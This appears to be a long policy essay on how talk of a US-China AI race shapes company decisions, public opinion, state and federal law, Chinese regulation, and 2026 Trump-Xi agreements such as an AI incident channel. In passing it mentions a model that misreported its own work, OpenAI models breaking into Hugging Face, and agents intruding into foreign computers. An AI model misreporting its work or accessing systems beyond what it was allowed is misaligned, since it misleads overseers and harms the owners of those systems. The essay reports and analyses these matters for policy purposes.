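The events of 2026 also suggest that domestic competition matters more than competition with China for now. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, commentators wondered whether China had wiped out the American lead, but OpenAI still slowed Astra three weeks later. Leike's complaint in 2024 was about products, while Kaplan's explanation in 2026 was about competitors in general, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American.

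Talk of racing may have effects of its own. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The company later shelved a model while Chinese developers were only months behind, so its statements to governments about China are a poor guide to how it handles its own launches.

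Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of a race does more damage in military AI. They think AI companies use the idea of an arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards than those engineers apply to other dangerous systems. Their counterexample is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. During the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr developed ways of deciding how much risk the public should accept from a technology, and for nuclear power he proposed a maximum of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

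A country can therefore race with a rival and still set strict limits on risk, although Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, which weren't part of the race. Safety suffered most in the part of the nuclear programme where the military thought minutes mattered. The US Air Force kept bombers with hydrogen bombs in the air for years to guard against a surprise attack. Bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium from the bombs.

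### Can safety work help a country compete?

If safety work also makes a country stronger, the trade-off in all these models is smaller than it looks. Khlaaf and Myers West make this case for military systems. An army that relies on AI its engineers haven't properly tested may make deadly mistakes, and an enemy can look for the flaws and exploit them. Security is the clearest example, because a country that lets a rival steal its best model has funded the rival's progress.

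Abiri claims more broadly that good regulation often speeds up innovation. Clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and companies report that well-designed procedures make development smoother. But much of the research he cites is about environmental rules. One review finds that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. That suggests AI safety rules might do little harm to a country's competitiveness, which is a weaker claim than that they help it win. AI rules could also do more harm than factory rules if they delay a technology that changes every few months.

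Avoiding accidents may matter more than either argument implies. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Rising costs had already reduced orders, but the accident made public opposition and regulation much stronger. An AI disaster could similarly slow AI development in the country that caused it, and a government that expects this has a selfish reason to be careful.

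The argument works best for safety work that makes a system do what its owner wants. Fixing a model that misreports its own work, for example, also helps OpenAI sell it, although Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". By contrast, keeping GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities from most customers mainly protects other people's computers, and a competitor could gain business by selling those abilities without restriction.

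## What race talk does to public opinion and domestic law

A law is harder to undo than a company's own safety policy, which the company can rewrite quickly. In the United States, opponents of AI laws often argue that China will win if American companies have to wait for regulators. Even if that argument is wrong, it could change what voters want and what legislators do.

### What a frame does

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some parts and leaves out others. In the usual definition, which the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in 1993, a frame identifies a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. An argument can do the same, but it gives reasons that a listener can dispute, while a frame relies on the choice of words and facts.

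Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that nearly matches the best American one. In the race frame, which presents AI policy as a contest between countries that one side will win, the problem is that America is losing ground. The culprit is China, or whoever has been slowing American companies down, and the remedy is to move faster. A reporter could also describe the release as a bargain for small businesses, which would call for wider use, or as a hacking tool that anyone can download, which would call for tighter safeguards. All three stories could be accurate, but a reader who sees only the first may accept most of the breakthrough argument without noticing that anyone has made it.

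*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) sorts American talk about AI into three frames. People who stress innovation tend to ask for research money and training, those who stress ethics tend to ask for stricter rules, and those who stress competition warn of losing to China. Frames can also affect who decides. If people see AI mainly as a national security question, it seems natural to leave it to military and economic specialists meeting in private.

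The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr believed that in a democracy, engineers should measure a technology's risks and elected officials should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have already used the race with China to take over that decision as well.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning about race talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They considered the dangers of both the talk and an actual race, including weaker safety work and a higher risk of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. The paper was conceptual, so it didn't measure how common race talk was or whether it changed anyone's mind.

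### How common race talk is

For *Mainframes*, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET searched more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of articles with this framing kept growing, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of them used the framing to explain events. Americans who used it to demand a change of policy came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

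For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted 1,702 uses of the competition frame, compared with 688 for fears of mass unemployment, 670 for an economic gold rush and 480 for killer robots. In 2020 the competition frame appeared about as often as the other three combined, but in only 1.3% of that year's AI articles. More than 95% of all the AI articles in the study used none of the four frames.

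Their list of sources suggests that the count includes a lot of marketing. Three press release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30%. The search looked for words such as "battle", "rivalry" and "strategic advantage" near a mention of AI, so a software firm claiming an edge over a competitor could count as race talk.

Schiff used a different method and got very different numbers for 2017 to 2019. The percentages below come from his counts, and one message can contain several frames.

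| Source | AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by the public | 4.9 million | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Tweets by members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

Competition appears in 69% of the newspaper's AI articles here, but in only about 1% of the articles that Imbrie and colleagues searched. The newspaper's coverage wasn't as different from everyone else's as those figures suggest. Schiff's method seems to pick up passing references to China much more readily than Imbrie's, and a long article has more room for them than a tweet. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) repeats an old test for a frame, that people other than the researcher should be able to recognise it. These two counts wouldn't do well on that test if anyone compared them article by article. The Congress row is the most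 useful because one method produced all three of its figures. Before ChatGPT, members tweeted about AI's ethical problems twice as often as about competition.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for the years since 2020, when race talk became much more prominent. The closest study is a close reading of six Senate hearings on AI held in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. Some witnesses portrayed the rules they disliked as impractical, and some as anti-American. This shows how they appealed to national loyalty but not how often, and six hearings before one subcommittee may not be typical of Congress.

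Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's March 2025 advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan. OpenAI brings up China in support of every proposal, including faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Rivalry with China is unlikely to have been the original reason for all of them.

### What happens when a survey mentions China

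GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a June 2018 survey in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an arms race on 2,000 American adults. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. Some then read a short news article. One version quoted a security official who wanted America to invest heavily and stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a catastrophic war, and a third quoted Stephen Hawking on the same danger and on using AI to benefit everyone.

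The participants then rated how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages. People weakly agreed with both, and their answers to one barely predicted their answers to the other (correlation −0.05).

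The call to stay ahead of China made no clear difference. Only the Musk article did, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. Hawking's warning about the same war had no such effect, so readers may have been reacting to Musk himself. The result could also be due to chance, because three articles and two statements made six tests. If none of the articles had an effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time.

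The experiment also lacks the comparison that matters most here, between people who had been told about a race and people who hadn't. Even the participants who read no article had learned that an arms race was beginning. A researcher could measure the effect of mentioning a race by asking half the sample whether AI companies should have to test their models before release, and asking the other half the same question with a sentence about China added. No one appears to have published such an experiment in 2025 or 2026.

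In a field experiment in late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*) sent emails about AI to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices got a story, some got expert information, and a control group got only a description of the organisation behind the email. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control group, and expert information by 28%. One story was about competition with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Emails about ethical issues drew as much engagement as those about economic and geopolitical ones.

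Schiff and Schiff measured clicks on links and webinar sign-ups. An aide may click on a story about China because it is alarming, and the legislator may still vote for strict rules. Still, the experiment suggests that talk of China is not especially good at getting politicians' attention, at least among state legislators before ChatGPT.

Recent polls show how much people's answers depend on the question, although the polls don't vary the wording at random. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China. In April 2026, Change Research asked voters to choose between that edge and stricter rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most preferred the rules, even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats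 and independents. The two surveys are compatible, because people can want to win and still value safety more. Americans' behavior also differs from what they tell pollsters. RAND points out that DeepSeek's chat program became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's American stores after its release in January 2025.

Chinese citizens seem at least as keen on regulating AI as Americans are, even though some American companies warn of an unregulated China. In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that support for regulation is highest in China, Britain and the United States. An earlier survey of students at elite Chinese universities, reported by the Jamestown Foundation, found that 85.3% wanted their government to regulate AI and 6% disagreed.

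A single survey answer is weak evidence about what a government will do. Most people have never had to think about licensing or audits, and "AI requires regulation" is easy to agree with because it leaves out what the rules would cost and who would write them. In November 2022, 82% of American adults told one pollster they supported regulation. When Monmouth University asked two months later about a federal agency to regulate AI, 55% were in favour. The April 2026 answers suggest that a legislator could vote for strict rules without angering most voters. They don't show that anyone would change their vote over the issue, whereas companies will spend millions on it.

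### The case for sacrificing regulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the race argument against AI laws the "Regulation Sacrifice". He writes that its supporters want to win first and fix the problems later. He thinks their case needs three premises: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty development removes.

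Abiri rejects the first because the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena website fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Arena's percentages understate the gap, but Abiri is right that the lead is short.

But a short lead doesn't settle the argument in Abiri's favour. If America is only seven months ahead, a law that delays its companies by eight months puts China in front. Someone who doesn't expect a lasting American lead can still oppose regulation for fear of falling behind. The case against AI laws therefore depends much more on the second premise than he suggests.

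Much of his argument against that premise compares good regulation with bad regulation, but the people he is answering want none. Britain's financial regulator lets new firms test products under supervision, and this scheme cut their approval time by 40% compared with the regulator's usual process. After Congress let the American drug regulator charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, its median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. This is a good reason to fund regulators properly, but ten months is longer than the whole American lead in AI.

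Other evidence is further from the subject. Abiri introduces one survey as early data on AI-specific rules, but it asked investors about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. IBM reported that common data standards cut the time it spent clearing outside data by 58%, though the company adopted those standards voluntarily. As an example on the other side, Abiri says the American banking law of 2010 raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

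He is more convincing when he says that the kind of rule matters more than whether there is one. If a law makes every American model a month late but doesn't slow the research behind it, the lead in released models falls from seven months to six and stays there. If the law slows the research itself by 5%, American companies lose 0.6 months of progress each year, and at China's present pace the lead lasts almost 12 years. If it slows research by half, the lead is gone in 14 months. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident is unlikely to slow research by even 5%, but a licence that takes half a year to get might do far more damage.

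On the third premise, Abiri argues that racing without rules makes countries less safe. He expects more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and finally AI systems that nobody can control. He adds that rivals would soon have the same capabilities anyway. That last point is more about leaks than deregulation, since a carefully regulated company that publishes its model's parameters gives them to everyone, while an unregulated company with good security may keep them secret. Security rules would help with this, but disclosure rules would do little.

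Overall, Abiri's case is strong against people who say that America can't afford any rules. It doesn't show that rules are free.

### Washington against the states

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, buying more AI for the government and discouraging state AI laws. The plan combines this race talk with some safety measures, including research on how to understand and control AI systems and government tests of whether frontier models threaten national security.

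In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to threaten some states with the loss of federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress to override state laws that burden AI developers while still protecting children. Trump needs Congress because a president can't repeal a state law by order.

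If the race frame were decisive, the states should have been losing.

| Measure | What race talk favoured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Rejecting it | Governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Passing it | Senate removed it, 99 votes to 1 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Rejecting it | Became law |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Rejecting it | Became law |
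| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Rejecting it | Became law |

SB 1047 would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky ways. A year later he signed SB 53, although talk of a race had grown louder.

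The proposed ban on state AI laws failed even more clearly. The House had passed it in May 2025, and supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. Republican governors were among those who objected, because they wanted to keep their powers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws.

The laws that passed are milder than the one that failed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report. The Illinois law will add yearly independent audits from 2028. None requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Fear of China may have helped to weaken the rules even where it didn't stop them from passing, though lobbying over costs would have pushed in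 the same direction.

### Did race talk change American policy?

The timing suggests that the race was more a justification for deregulation than a cause of it. During the 2024 campaign, Trump promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI safety, and he did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. A week later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right, because Biden's order had hobbled American companies without asking whether China would do the same, which Sacks said it obviously would not. China had already had binding rules on generative AI for 17 months, and R1 can't have prompted a decision that Trump had announced months earlier.

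Companies were using much the same argument about China well before the present race, against different rules in different years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Abiri adds that Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

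According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers who favour regulating AI until he mentions China, then say that American companies must win. This is the most direct evidence that race talk changes minds in Washington, but it comes from an opponent of regulation describing how persuasive he is. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told the same publication that experienced lobbyists talk about China so much because it works. They may also do it because their clients like to hear it.

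Race talk is more likely to have caused the controls on chip exports. The industry mostly didn't want them, and Nvidia, one of America's most valuable companies, expected to lose about $8 billion of sales because of them in a single quarter of 2025. That makes the controls hard to explain as a favour to business. Officials imposed them because they feared what China would do with the chips.

People who agree about the race can cite the need to win it to justify opposite policies. At a conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control, but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, at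 the same event, put beating China ahead of regulation.

Trump's statements in autumn 2026 show the same loose link between rivalry with China and positions on regulation. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave America far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed any form of robust regulation. He treated China as a rival throughout, so the rivalry can't explain why his position on rules changed.

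Party loyalty may explain more. Republicans usually want less regulation of business, with or without a foreign rival. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to see how a bipartisan subject might come to divide the parties (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). If AI becomes an ordinary partisan issue, each side will mostly use talk of China as another argument for what it already wanted. Campaign money could have a similar effect. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that would help China gain AI superiority.

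As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, test frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had yet passed, and none would override stronger state laws. One, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer. Senior legislators are still drafting such bills, so the race has not made regulation unthinkable.

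Rendall and colleagues mention that the American government dismissed most of its own employees working on AI, including those working on safety. This fits badly with the idea that a desire to win drives American policy, since a country that was serious about a race would presumably have kept them.

### Rules in Beijing

China regulates AI more strictly than American talk of a race implies. Rules on the algorithms that recommend content took effect in March 2022, and the Interim Measures for generative AI followed in August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the public have to register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

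Under these rules, regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months in 2023. Abiri fairly cites this as evidence that China isn't a lawless competitor. But it also shows that a security assessment can delay a company by about as long as the whole American lead, which weakens his claim that well-designed rules needn't slow anyone down. Approval later became routine, with eleven companies approved by early September 2023 and 346 services registered by March 2025.

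Abiri also uses the 2023 measures to argue that Beijing makes its own regulation sacrifice. The first draft would have required a licence for every service and demanded that AI output be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version dropped both requirements and applies only to services for the public, so a laboratory can train and test a model privately without seeking approval. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang calls this approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

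Competition with America is one plausible reason for the changes. Chinese officials describe AI as a contest between major powers, and they knew that ChatGPT had put American companies ahead. But the government had good reasons to help the industry even without a rival, because the economy was weak in 2023 and a long crackdown on technology companies, which had just ended, had frightened investors. Beijing holds no open hearings on such rules, so outsiders have to guess at its motives from successive drafts and published speeches.

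Beijing gave up the demands that would have slowed development most but kept political control of what chatbots tell the public. A government that put winning above everything else would have dropped the censorship too, since checking a model's political answers takes time and doesn't make it more capable. Likewise, the AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promises to support research and computing and also to monitor risks more closely.

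American race talk can still affect the Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when Trump's Action Plan came out. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but officials in Washington who want stricter rules similarly have to explain why China won't take advantage of them.

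## What race talk does to cooperation between rivals

The United States and China may need each other's help to avoid an AI disaster, and people disagree about whether race talk makes that help less likely. Some think race talk makes agreement impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define the case for racing as the view that a government should avoid rules that would slow its own developers and should try to slow its rival's. A government that followed this view would have to reject a treaty limiting AI, and its efforts to slow its rival would give that rival little reason to trust it.

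Others think governments negotiate only when they are frightened, so warnings about a dangerous race bring rivals into talks. Nuclear history seems to support both views, because the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads and signed a series of treaties during the same decades.

### Bombs, hotlines and treaties

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to bomb plants, and its inspectors would have wide access. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

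The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the same steps in the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss controls. Only the United States had any stocks, so this would have disarmed it before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were building. The American order would have let inspectors into the Soviet Union while America was still armed. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow could veto it in the Security Council and it was never adopted.

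There was plenty of fear. Baruch told the delegates they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". But only one side had the atomic bomb, so any first step would have left one side or the other exposed.

The United States has no monopoly on AI, but it and China could still quarrel over who moves first toward cooperation. When Graylin and colleagues visited Shanghai in July 2026, the most common Chinese request was for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists as a sign of good faith. Sceptics reply that America would give up something concrete in exchange for goodwill.

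The hotline between Washington and Moscow was much easier to agree on. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter in which Khrushchev proposed a way to end the crisis took around half a day to reach Kennedy. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors, and it didn't matter that America had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

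The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 went further, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The public was worried about fallout, especially after an American test in 1954 poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Governments could also detect most of the banned tests from abroad. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspections. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Khrushchev offered two or three, so the negotiators left underground tests out.

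The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence that the way leaders talk matters. In June of that year, Kennedy gave a speech praising the achievements of the Soviet people and asking Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Cold War. Soviet newspapers printed it, and the following month negotiators finished the treaty in under two weeks. But Kennedy also promised in the speech that America wouldn't be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere, and he and Khrushchev had recently lived through the Cuban missile crisis, so it's impossible to say how much the friendlier words achieved on their own.

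The treaty reduced fallout without ending the arms race. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it, all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

A released AI model is a little like a nuclear test in the atmosphere, because any government can examine it. A model that a company trains and uses only internally is more like an underground test, which is harder to detect. An agreement on released models would therefore be easier to check than one on internal models, but it could lead companies to keep their most dangerous work internal.

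Washington and Moscow supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 for a different reason: neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s. Nine have it today, though the treaty is only one of the reasons. The five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire the bomb, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

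The United States and China similarly share an interest in keeping powerful AI away from criminals and terrorists. Graylin thinks proposals about cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons are more likely to interest Beijing than warnings that AI could escape human control. But an AI version of the treaty would clash with China's policy of publishing its models' parameters, because nobody can take them back once thousands of people have downloaded them.

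Rough equality mattered most when the superpowers limited their own arsenals. They signed their first such agreement in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles and both sides had satellites to count the launchers. This is discouraging for AI, because a country that thinks it is well ahead has little reason to accept a limit.

An accident can also produce an agreement. In June 2026 WIRED reported that Chinese and American researchers feared a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told the public nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours.

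In 1962 and 1986, governments feared a disaster that neither side wanted. Race talk encourages a different fear, that of coming second, and the obvious response to that fear is to speed up. Race talk helps diplomacy only if it also makes people worry about a disaster that neither side wants.

### What the two governments have agreed about AI

The first declaration on AI risk that both countries signed came from the summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed that many of the risks were "inherently international in nature" and called for cooperation. They didn't commit to any limits or inspections.

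In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes them as also agreeing not to build AI into nuclear command systems. The White House's summary included only human control over the decision and prudence in military AI. Those commitments would still allow AI to analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response.

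China has meanwhile put forward plans for governing AI globally. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Its members include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. Xi has promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and said that AI shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

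The organisation deals much more with access to AI than with limits on it. Graylin suspects Beijing wants to set standards before the United Nations does, but he thinks its programme of training and shared computing closely matches what the UN is proposing. He would like Western governments to take part as observers.

It is harder to tell how seriously China takes the worst risks. Graylin found that Chinese labs mostly treat safety as obeying the rules, and that regulators worry mainly about political content. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw a fast-growing network of Chinese safety institutes. He quotes a leading safety researcher who said Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me". Both could be right, because a new institute can do good research without any power over the labs.

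Trump and Xi have met three times this year. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* noted that the new trade board seemed to leave AI, chips and export controls "outside the room". According to a more hopeful account from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), the meeting helped make AI part of a practical strategic dialogue.

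On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country warn the other about AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue within the countries' regular trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

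At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to the incident channel and to a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due by November. The White House also announced that they had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which likens the channel to the nuclear hotline, quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese text still uses "AI".

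Trump and Xi described the summit's purpose differently. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Trump told reporters that America wouldn't be "putting on brakes" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most measurements suggest.

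In November Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). There doesn't seem to be any public report that the round planned for that month took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more vaguely for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation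 or how anyone would verify compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The rivalry continued that same week, when the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

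Race talk clearly didn't prevent these agreements, since Trump spent the year promising to win. But the agreements didn't require either country to slow down, open up a data centre or let the other have better chips, so they resemble the hotline more than the test ban. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks they may be close to the most the present relationship allows. He thinks China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

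People also disagree about which fear led to the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted them because it feared losing. The timing fits, since news of the planned dialogue came out on 21 July, within days of the release of Kimi K3. But Bessent's proposal was about incidents, and a government worried mainly about Chinese models would have asked for something else. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that month, which gave both governments an example of an accident that could cross a border.

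### Making a hotline work

A nuclear hotline connects leaders who already know that something has gone wrong, but when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer, the government of the country where the agent was built may be the last to find out.

Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. He suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely trigger for a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

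American reporting rules are too slow for this, since even New York's law will allow companies 72 hours to report an incident. An AI agent can do a great deal of damage in that time, and a foreign government that detects the attack before it is warned may think it was deliberate. Companies would have to warn Washington within hours, before they fully understood what had happened, and Washington would have to be willing to tell Beijing about an embarrassing failure by an American firm.

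Military communications show how slowly such arrangements can develop. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese defence officials spent two days in early November discussing how to prevent crises and communicate during them. They were still working on an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing had announced after the September summit. Disagreements within the American government had helped delay it.

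Participants in one session at the Shanghai conference discussed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent for AI. The American and Soviet navies reached that agreement in 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres and occasional collisions. It set rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, without settling any wider dispute. An AI version could begin with a common list of incident types and a standard form for reporting them. Graylin likes the precedent because the two sides expected to remain enemies.

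### Research that rivals could share

American and Chinese AI researchers cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries write more AI papers together than those from any other pair of countries. China has been the most common foreign partner for American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

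Working together on safety can still help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers: joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help one side more than the other, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to plant a hidden flaw. They compare four kinds of work and sort them into two groups rather than ranking all four.

| Kind of work | What it involves | Judgement | Main concern |
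|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about AI systems, chips or data centres | Less challenging | Inspectors may learn secrets, or a rival may build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Shared procedures, safety frameworks and definitions of an incident | Less challenging | Countries may shape the standards to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | More challenging | A rival could use them to build better AI |
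| Evaluations | Joint tests of what models can do | More challenging | Tests for weapons-related skills can reveal sensitive knowledge |

Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can be safe if the two sides choose carefully what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's planes fly overhead and take photographs, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. To stop a rival from hiding a flaw in a verification tool, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in public and paying outsiders to look for weaknesses.

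They also give a case in which a country made itself safer by sharing information with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how its basic electronic locks for nuclear weapons worked. The locks made an unauthorised explosion less likely, and explaining the simple early versions revealed little about the weapons themselves.

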